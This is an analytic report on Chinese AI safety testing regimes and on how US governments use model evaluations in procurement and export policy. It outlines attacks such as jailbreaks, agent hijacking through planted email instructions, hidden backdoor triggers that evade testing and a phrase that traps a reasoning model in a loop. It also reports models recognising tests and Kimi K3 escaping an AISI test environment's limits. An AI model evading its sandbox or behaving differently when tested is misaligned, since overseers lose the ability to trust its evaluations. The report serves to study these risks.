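The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks, based on what the model writes before any filtering.

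Because this is an overall rate, a chatbot can do very badly on one risk and still pass. Suppose a company asks all 2,000 questions, and 50 are about terrorism. The chatbot could fail all 50 and still reach 90% if it failed no more than 150 of the others.

A chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. The company must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set must cover subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes, so the model has to discuss them without violating "socialist core values". This gives developers a reason to train models on official accounts, and CAISI's CCP alignment score measures agreement with those accounts.

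A service must be registered before it can open, but a bad benchmark score doesn't take a model off the market. The standard covers services offered to the public through a chat window or a programming interface, so it doesn't seem to cover someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them privately. A registered company still has duties after launch, including monitoring the service and repeating its own safety assessment after an important update.

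Many companies go through this process. Guangdong province alone had 195 registered models by October 2026, according to *广东已备案195款大模型，位居全国前列* (陈, 2026). But the standard's English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are given the fierce competition among Chinese companies.

Local authorities help smaller companies to comply. In September 2026 a Shanghai testing centre opened a public platform that automatically checks models for illegal content, bias and factual errors (上海经信委, *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台*, 2026). The centre says the platform judges violations with at least 95% accuracy. Errors could still change the result for a model close to the pass mark. If the platform misjudged 5% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, a model with exactly 90% acceptable answers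 would score 86% and appear to fail.

### CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT launched its benchmark in April 2024 with the AI Industry Alliance of China, and more than 30 organisations have helped build it. It has over a million test items and uses more than 20 attack methods, including jailbreaks and hidden instructions. The items cover over 30 types of risk in three areas: legal and political red lines, data security, and social ethics. In 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark into five areas, including one for "frontier" risks.

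The most detailed results concern models that write code. CAICT used pieces of real open-source programs to build about 15,000 test items, many with malicious instructions. In an invented example, a tester might show a model an online shop's payment code and ask it to add a backdoor "for a training exercise". The items cover nine programming languages, 14 kinds of task and 13 methods of attack.

In July 2025 CAICT published ratings for 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu, now Z.ai. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

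CAICT named the companies but anonymized most of its results. The totals still show that at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models were rated medium or high risk, because eleven models received those ratings and only six of the models tested came from DeepSeek and Zhipu. DeepSeek's ratings remain unclear, since both of its models could have been among the four safest or the two most dangerous.

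In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 involved sensitive categories. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a filter that checks only the final answer would miss this material. CAICT's research also describes a fault that researchers at Peking University found in R1. When they entered the phrase "The distance between two paths in a tree", the model kept reasoning and couldn't stop. Attackers can use such a fault to waste the operator's computing power.

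Other findings are hard to use without model names or base rates. CAICT reported that attacks caused a 200% rise in harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, but even after tripling, the rate could still be low. CAICT also found that language models made things up in more than 10% of their output, and that models handling several media did so in more than 30%. These figures are a reason to check any model's answers, but they don't help readers choose between models.

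CAICT has maintained its benchmark more consistently than others in China. As of mid-2025, it was publishing results every quarter, while SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking group, hadn't updated its main safety test since January 2024. Ding first concluded that CAICT was narrowing its work, based on an update about false statements, but corrected himself after finding the coding tests.

For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, and said it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The planned tests covered language models, AI smartphones and the platforms developers use to build models.

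### The benchmark announced in July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre asked companies and experts to help it build a new safety benchmark, with applications due the next day. It said existing frameworks couldn't meet the complex needs of safety governance (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

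The benchmark is meant to measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with automated stress tests and fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to see what breaks it. The plan covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the registration standard, which the centre helped to draft. The new benchmark will therefore probably test much the same content, but with a common method that would let regulators compare models.

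The centre doesn't appear to have published any results by early December. This isn't surprising, since 证券时报's *大模型安全测评基准共建行动正式启动* described the benchmark in July as under construction, and companies were still being recruited that month.

A different national benchmark, version 4.0 of "Qiusuo", came out in October. It covers chips, models, products, industrial uses and safety governance, according to 新京报's *求索”4.0上线！国内首个人工智能全产业链评测基准发布* (2026). It gives manufacturers a common test procedure for the whole industry, so its release is not evidence that the July project is finished.

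### The Shanghai laboratory's red and yellow lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests are much closer to AISI's. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed models for seven dangers: hacking, biological and chemical misuse, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

For each danger, the laboratory looked at where someone might use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities the harm would require. It then used two thresholds, a yellow line and a red line. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone. The yellow line is an early warning, and models that cross it need stronger protections. The red line marks a risk the laboratory considers intolerable.

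No model crossed a red line in July 2025, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were also in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical misuse too.

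These zones are easy to understand, but a model's zone depends on both what the model can do and where the laboratory drew the line. The green rating for hacking is also out of date, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has since completed attacks on simulated company networks in AISI's tests, which models from mid-2025 could not do.

The laboratory published an update in February 2026, also called *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It used more complex hacking scenarios and tested whether one language model could persuade another. It also tested whether agents become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools, and tried out protections against these dangers. The update covered only five of the original seven dangers, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical misuse.

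Tests for deception are also getting harder to interpret, because Chinese models increasingly recognise that they are being tested. Chow cites DeepSeek V4 Pro, which wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

### How do China's aims differ from those of AISI and CAISI?

The registration standard and the Western institutes overlap surprisingly little. The Shanghai laboratory's risk reports are on the Western side of the divide:

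| Risk | Registration standard | Shanghai laboratory's risk reports | AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned political content | Yes | No | No, but CAISI has scored agreement with party narratives |
| Exposure of personal data | Yes | No | Mainly in tests of agents |
| False statements | Yes | No | Occasionally |
| Hacking | Not listed separately | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Not listed separately | Yes, in 2025 | Yes |
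| Loss of control | Not listed separately | Yes | Yes, mainly AISI |

The standard's broad entries on national security and illegal content could cover requests for help making a weapon or a computer virus. But testing whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers doesn't measure how much damage the model could do as an agent, so a model that is very good at breaking into networks could still pass registration.

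Most of CAICT's published results concern content, data and false statements, but its coding tests deal with cybercrime. Its first benchmark in 2024 also included questions about power-seeking and hostility to humanity.

Official concern about loss of control has grown since then. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a September 2024 safety framework from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, included a loss-of-control scenario in which an AI gets hold of outside resources, copies itself and seeks power. A year later the regulator added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Joint guidelines on AI agents from May 2026 require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and say that users should have the final say over an agent's decisions.

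The danger is no longer hypothetical for Chinese models. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of an AISI test environment.

Testing has changed less than these policies. The six areas in the July 2026 benchmark don't include hacking ability, biological misuse or loss of control. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised on Chinese AI rules, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that the rules for the most advanced AI don't require regular red-teaming. They rely mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government in time.

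Researchers are moving faster. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a laboratory of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences have presented a benchmark for frontier risks, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

A company and a university in Shanghai tested 38 Chinese and foreign models for scientific misuse by asking them 313 high-risk science questions, as 沈 (2026) reports in *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布*. Plain requests succeeded 7.6% of the time. When the testers disguised a request as part of a harmless scenario and added examples, 53.8% succeeded. They also checked the answers against scientific literature and found that 55.1% were both fairly reliable and at high risk of misuse. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2, by contrast, didn't measure accuracy.

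### Only 31 of 857 releases had a published safety result

The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For nine of the 31, the result was available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result for that particular model.

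The count is based only on published test results. The companies may have tested the other models privately, and any company that launched a registered chatbot had to assess it. But customers and outside researchers can't check unpublished results. This is a serious gap for open-weight models, because a business that downloads one takes over responsibility for its safety and may have no test results to build on.

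The 3.6% figure also depends on what counts as a release. Developers often publish the same model in several sizes, so one missing report could count several times. Old or very small models also lower the percentage, although they may pose little danger. A separate figure for each company's most capable model would be more useful.

In July 2025, 18 Chinese companies described 43 of their safety practices under a voluntary pledge that CAICT had drafted, including how they organise safety teams and respond to emergencies. But a description of a company's red-teaming methods doesn't show how often attacks on its latest model succeeded.

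In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in what the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud and the American companies xAI and Meta disclosed about their risk assessments. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, so its figure can't show how much worse disclosure is for them than for American ones.

### Are China's testers independent and open?

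CAICT has a conflict of interest similar to CAISI's. It exists partly to help China's technology industry grow, and it runs its benchmark with an industry alliance. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu also helped with its 2026 safety report. Ant Group, its partner in testing DeepSeek's R1, is an affiliate of Alibaba, whose Qwen models compete with DeepSeek's. These ties don't make the 6% figure wrong, but an independent group needs to repeat the test because a rival's affiliate helped run it.

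The companies also have a say in the registration rules. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted the national standard. Their advice is useful because they know how models work, but they also benefit if the standard is easy to meet. The Shanghai laboratory has a different conflict of interest because, unlike AISI and CAISI, it develops models itself.

Companies can also choose whether to enter CAICT's certification tests. A company that expects a bad result can stay out, so the certified models may be safer than the rest. CAISI avoids this problem with Chinese open-weight models by downloading the ones it wants to test. Customers may also treat a certificate as a guarantee, a problem AISI avoids by never certifying a model as safe.

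CAICT is about as secretive about model names as AISI was in its 2024 tests and its Trends Report, and less open than CAISI has been about Chinese models. Its anonymous ratings are even harder to act on than AISI's colour names were, because readers can't follow one model from test to test. The test of 313 science questions shows that Chinese testers can publish a ranking that includes domestic models, although a private company and a university ran that test.

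China's system is stronger in one respect, because its regulators can use registration to keep a product off the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted government tests to be backed by that power. But Chinese regulators use it mainly to control what chatbots say. The Shanghai laboratory's red lines would be a better guide to which models are too dangerous to release, and registration doesn't require companies to stay below them.

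## How have governments used the results in procurement and export policy?

Government tests have supported restrictions on Chinese AI more often than they have caused them. Several governments barred DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, months before CAISI published its evaluation, and mostly because of how the app handled data. The US order that removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies in 2026 gives much the same reason. In November 2026, two House committees used a CAISI finding more directly, in a report that recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work. Both sides of the dispute over chip exports can cite CAISI's estimate of how far China is behind, but the estimate doesn't show why.

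### Which came first, the bans or the tests?

The dates show which decisions CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation could have influenced:

| Date | Event | Could the evaluation have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|
| January and February 2025 | Texas, Australia and three South Korean ministries block DeepSeek on government devices | No |
| April 2025 | The House Select Committee on the CCP calls DeepSeek a "profound threat" | No |
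| June 2025 | Members of Congress introduce the No Adversarial AI Act | No |
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI publishes the evaluation | – |
| December 2025 | Congress restricts DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' systems | Possibly |
| 24 July 2026 | The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) orders civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek | Possibly |
| 20 November 2026 | Two House committees report on Chinese models in American companies | Yes, though their foreword cites a later CAISI result |

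South Korean ministries blocked the DeepSeek app over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Those concerns were a reason to block the app regardless of the results of any later test of the model.

The No Adversarial AI Act would keep AI models from all "foreign adversary" countries off federal computer systems. It had not become law by 19 October 2026, when its sponsor, John Moolenaar, said in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) what it would do "if passed". The December 2025 law, part of that year's defence legislation, is narrower and targeted DeepSeek in national security systems used for intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

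The DHS order closed much of the remaining gap by requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. It rests on a 2018 law that lets a council of federal agencies recommend excluding a risky supplier. Agencies can ask for an exception, for example if removal would disrupt essential work. The order doesn't apply to private companies or individuals.

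Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, says that DHS did not specify the security threats. But Bot Mutiny quotes a section of the order that lists several. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the authorities wide access to companies' systems, and the service collects personal information. Prompts typed by government staff could therefore reach Chinese intelligence.

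DHS made only one claim about the models themselves, that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which is vaguer than the hijacking results CAISI had already published. Bot Mutiny names three of the sources in the order's footnotes, none of them a CAISI evaluation: DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and a security firm's analysis of the iPhone app. CAISI's results may still have played a part, because its parent department, Commerce, has a seat on the council that recommended the order, but the public reasons would support the order without them.

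### The House report of November 2026

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the CCP began a joint investigation in April 2026. They used three American companies as case studies: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, has five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
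- Low cost, easy customisation and good performance drive adoption, and the US has no competitive open-weight alternative.
- Much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models.
- China gives models away as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them.
- The risks are growing, and ordinary evaluations may miss some differences in how Chinese models behave.

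The case studies are good evidence that companies have adopted Chinese models. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not have included any of this use.

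The committees also accept that running a Chinese model in the US greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data straight to China. Airbnb does this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The main argument for the DHS order is therefore much weaker for companies that do the same.

In their foreword, the two chairmen cite NIST's judgement that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. Their claim that it could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview comes from an American developer, evidently Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They conclude that it is no longer safe to assume China is six months behind in areas such as hacking. AISI's result for Kimi K3.1 Pro supports their conclusion, but Epoch AI's estimate of a longer lag for GLM-5.3 makes the evidence less clear than the foreword suggests.

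The report makes 12 recommendations, and *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of them. The committees want the US to develop its own open-weight models, evaluate Chinese ones systematically, and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. A buyer can't comply with a ban on Chinese models without knowing whether a supplier's chatbot is a renamed copy of Qwen. The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress or an agency acts on them.

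#### What might an ordinary evaluation miss?

A model could behave well on almost every input and badly on a rare one. In a mild example, CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects, which a test with only neutral prompts would have missed. A deliberate trigger would be much harder to find. Suppose a model inserts a security flaw only when the prompt contains a phrase found in one prompt in a million (an invented figure). A tester who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of using the phrase.

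A good test result therefore can't prove that a model is free of hidden behaviour. This limit applies to models from any country, and it isn't evidence that a particular Chinese model has a hidden trigger. The argument for treating Chinese models differently has to rest on something else, such as the power Chinese authorities have over developers. An agency may reasonably give that power a lot of weight when choosing software for a power grid, and much less when choosing a tool to summarise public documents.

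### Does an insecure model justify a ban?

The case for excluding a model because of its test results has four steps:

| Step | What the tests show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The model is insecure | Strong evidence for DeepSeek's 2025 models, weaker for GLM-5.2 | Whether newer models have the same faults |
| The weakness remains in the buyer's set-up | Very little, because CAISI ran the Chinese models without filters | How much filters and restricted tools would help |
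| Better alternatives are available | GPT-5 and Opus 4 were much harder to hijack | Whether there is a better model to download |
| The buyer should exclude the model | Nothing directly | Whether conditions on its use would be enough |

CAISI's results support the claim that particular models are insecure, but are a poor basis for banning all of a country's models. GLM-5.2, for example, withstood every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried. The type of weakness also matters. A tax office has little reason to fear that its staff will jailbreak a model to get help with a crime, but it should worry that an agent reading taxpayers' emails could be hijacked.

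The largest gap in the evidence is whether a weakness survives in the buyer's system. Suppose a tax office receives 1,000 malicious emails a year, which would hijack a DeepSeek agent 60% of the time and an American one 5% of the time (all figures here are invented). A filter that stops 90% of the attacks on either agent would cut the successful ones from 600 to 60 with DeepSeek and from 50 to 5 with the American model. The DeepSeek agent would still be hijacked 12 times as often, and 60 successful attacks may still be far too many. But if the agent can't send emails or open taxpayers' files, most of those attacks will achieve nothing.

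Whether a buyer has a better alternative to DeepSeek depends on its needs. In 2025, an agency that could use GPT-5 through a secure American service had a more robust option. An agency that had to run the model on its own machines would have been choosing between DeepSeek and something like gpt-oss, whose advantage was less clear. The House committees also found that the US "lacks a competitive open-weight alternative" at the price and performance buyers want, which weakens the case that a better alternative exists.

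Even if the first three steps hold, they show only that the agency should buy something else. A general ban needs a further argument, probably a practical one. Many agencies don't have the staff to test models or build filters, so a simple rule may be safer than hundreds of separate judgements. But the rule also excludes harmless uses. The DHS order covers third-party products built on DeepSeek, so it seems to exclude an offline translation tool based on a retrained copy, even if no data could leave the building.

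#### Data sent to China is a different risk

CAISI's tests of downloaded copies didn't measure what happens to data on DeepSeek's servers. The two risks depend on how an agency uses the model:

| How the agency uses DeepSeek | Does DeepSeek receive its data? | Do CAISI's hijacking results apply? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app or service | Yes | Only as a rough guide, since the service may have filters |
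| A copy hosted by an American cloud company | Not in normal use | Yes, if the agent has no extra protection |
| A copy on the agency's own machines | Not in normal use | Yes, if the agent has no extra protection |

An agency could therefore remove the data risk by downloading the model and still have an agent that is easy to hijack. It could also use a very secure model through a service that stores every prompt abroad. Banning the app requires evidence about privacy policies, servers and the law, which DHS provided, while banning the weights requires evidence like CAISI's or an argument about hidden behaviour.

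### Testing when the government buys

CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. According to NIST, CAISI will support evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, GSA's platform where federal agencies can try out AI models. NIST describes this role as support, which suggests that GSA will still decide what to buy.

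Testing the product an agency would actually use, with its filters, tools and permissions, could fill the largest gap in the case for using test results in procurement. If an agency wants an AI agent to sort incoming mail, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could plant hidden instructions in sample emails, count how often the agent follows them, and then repeat the test with fewer permissions. The result would be more useful to that agency than the same model's score in CAISI's standard set-up.

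USAi opened in 2025 with American models, so the agreement may do more to help agencies choose between American products than to keep Chinese ones out. GSA would also need to repeat tests after purchase.

### Bans don't stop attackers, so Britain uses tests for warnings

A purchasing rule controls only what the buyer uses, so it can't stop an attacker from using the same model. The House committees describe breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers more than a year earlier.

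The UK's public use of its test results, in warnings like the one AISI issued with Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores, is better suited to the danger of attackers using AI models. The advice to invest in basic protections is useful whichever country made the attacker's model, and whether or not the organisation at risk uses AI itself. But organisations don't have to follow the advice, and a hospital that can't afford to replace its old systems may agree with it and remain just as exposed.

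### Does the lag show that chip controls work?

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Companies need large numbers of these chips to train and run leading models, so the controls should slow Chinese developers down. Supporters can point to CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind.

That argument assumes that a shortage of chips causes most of the lag, and that the controls cause most of the shortage. CAISI's tests don't measure either effect. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute put China about seven months behind and named weaknesses in capital and talent as well as semiconductors, any of which could contribute to the lag.

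The best-known series also has no earlier period for comparison. Epoch AI's average lag of seven months for Chinese models covers only the years since 2023, after the first controls. It therefore can't show how much of the gap the controls caused, because Chinese models might have been just as far behind without them or might have drawn level.

A simple calculation shows how the same lag fits different stories. Suppose a model's ability depends only on computing power, and leading developers double theirs every six months. The delay from a chip shortage is then:

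delay = 6 months × log₂(computing power without controls ÷ computing power with controls)

CAISI could report the same eight-month lag whether the controls had a large or a small effect. To use invented figures, suppose the controls cut a Chinese developer's computing power to a quarter, which sets it back two doublings, or 12 months. An eight-month lag would then mean that something else, such as better methods, had made up four months. If the controls only halve its computing power, they set it back six months, and other weaknesses add two.

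#### What would a shrinking lag mean?

People draw opposite conclusions about export controls when Chinese models' lag behind American ones shrinks. The US could tighten the controls if Chinese companies are catching up because restricted chips still reach them, but the controls may not be worth their cost to American chipmakers if those companies are catching up through better methods.

A House panel accused China of using "sophisticated smuggling networks" to get restricted chips (Pearson, 2026, *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*). It also accused China of extracting abilities from American models through large-scale fraud. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI wrote that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to The News, the US-China Economic and Security Review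 Commission, which advises Congress, put more emphasis on China's open-source developers, saying they "innovate close to the frontier despite significant compute constraints".

Other evidence could help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Chip controls hold China back | The lag grows some months after the US tightens the rules and shrinks after it loosens them; developers with fewer chips fall further behind |
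| Smuggled chips help China catch up | Shipping records and seizures show enough banned chips to train leading models |
| Copying American models helps it catch up | Chinese models do worst where American models refuse to answer, and progress slows when American companies block the accounts |
| Better methods help it catch up | An independent laboratory gets the same result with the published method and the same computing power |
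| American companies hold back their best models | The lag is longer when measured by the date a model was finished than by its release date |

The most useful missing fact is the number and type of chips each developer used for each model. CAISI could publish its own estimate, with a margin of error, beside each lag it reports. Test scores alone give only hints. Kimi K3's weakness at browser attacks, for example, could come from copying a filtered American model or from less attention to that skill.

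The right response also depends on whether the explanation is smuggling or copying. Smuggling is a reason to enforce chip rules better. Tighter chip rules would do little to stop someone collecting a model's answers through fake accounts, so copying is a reason for American companies to check their customers more carefully. The House Select Committee's April 2025 report on DeepSeek recommended strengthening export controls and preparing in case they fail, according to CyberScoop.

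The lag also doesn't measure one of the main effects of export controls, which is to limit how many chips a country has. A country with ten times as many chips as another can run about ten times as many agents, which makes it more powerful even if their models are equally good. Controls could therefore matter a great deal even if the lag fell to zero.

The published tests came too late to explain one existing export restriction. In January 2025, the Commerce Department added Zhipu, now Z.ai, to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. CAISI took that name in June 2025 and published its first report on a Zhipu model in July 2026.

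### Could CAISI test a model within 72 hours?

Remler proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. The assessment would cover weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking, according to a translation in the Chinese magazine 文化纵横. Other proposals in the same report include cybersecurity alerts about Chinese models, a classified testing programme under the Department of Energy and monthly meetings with allies.

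Remler complained in June 2026 that all three assessments published by then had come out weeks or months late. This is a little unfair to the report on V4 Pro, which DeepSeek had released only in late April, but none of CAISI's reports would have met the deadline:

| Model | Released | Results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About eight months |
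| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | December 2025 | At least 25 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Late April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Less than two weeks |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 days |

Part of the delay is easy to avoid, since CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 nine days before it published the results. But testers have to leave things out to work faster. The Kimi K3 report, for example, covered only hacking. In three days, CAISI could run known jailbreaks, public hijacking attacks and some automated benchmarks. It would struggle to tailor attacks to the model, review long test records for cheating or find out whether a low score came from a faulty installation.

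CAISI could publish a short, clearly preliminary assessment after 72 hours and a full one a month later. The early assessment would be much more useful to companies that adopt new models within days than for a federal purchase that takes months. It would be most valuable when a developer opens a model to users before publishing its weights, as Moonshot and Z.ai have done, because a bad result could still persuade the developer to delay publishing them.

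Remler also wants governments to measure what Chinese models can do, rather than how far they trail American ones, because rankings cause "complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap narrows". This is good advice for cyber defence. A hospital needs to know whether a downloadable model can break into its network, and knowing that an American model could do it faster doesn't help. Remler doesn't always follow the advice, though, and supports it partly with CAISI's "12 times" figure for hijacking, which is a relative measure.

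Better testing doesn't have to lead to a ban on Chinese models. An August 2026 commentary in Just Security, written by the CNAS report's author, argued that neither banning these models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. The version published by CNAS (2026) also calls for direct action to "degrade China's AI developers", so its position isn't neutral.

### Should a body that promotes American AI grade its rivals?

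CAISI's tasks include supporting the adoption of American AI abroad, so it has a reason to make Chinese models look bad. Outsiders can't fully check many of its choices, including its private benchmarks, the American models it uses for comparison and its list of Chinese Communist Party talking points. NIST published the findings of the DeepSeek evaluation below a statement by the Commerce Secretary that promoted American AI.

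文化纵横 made a broader accusation in the introduction to its translation of Remler's report, telling readers that American warnings about such security threats ultimately serve to lobby for suppressing China. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted experts who called the House investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is state-run and not a neutral source, and neither criticism identifies an error in a CAISI test.

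Several facts count against the objection. Other testers, including Cisco's researchers, have found some of the same weaknesses. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models, such as V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. A body that wanted only to discredit Chinese products could have left these results out. AISI, which has no stake in American sales, joined CAISI in testing Kimi K3. AISI is not fully independent, though, because Britain is a close ally of the US and AISI depends on American companies for access.

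These replies are more convincing for some results than for others. Modest bias couldn't explain the huge gap on jailbreaks, but it could easily make a six-month lag look like eight months. CAISI's conflict of interest should therefore worry people who cite the lag in debates over export controls more than people who use the jailbreak results to design a filter.

Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it voted to split up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because the agency's jobs of promoting and regulating nuclear power conflicted. Congress could likewise move the promotion of American AI from CAISI to another part of the Commerce Department. Without a new law, CAISI could let a laboratory in a neutral country rerun a sample of the private tests and publish the tested company's reply beside the results. The Commerce Secretary could also put his views in a separate press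 release.
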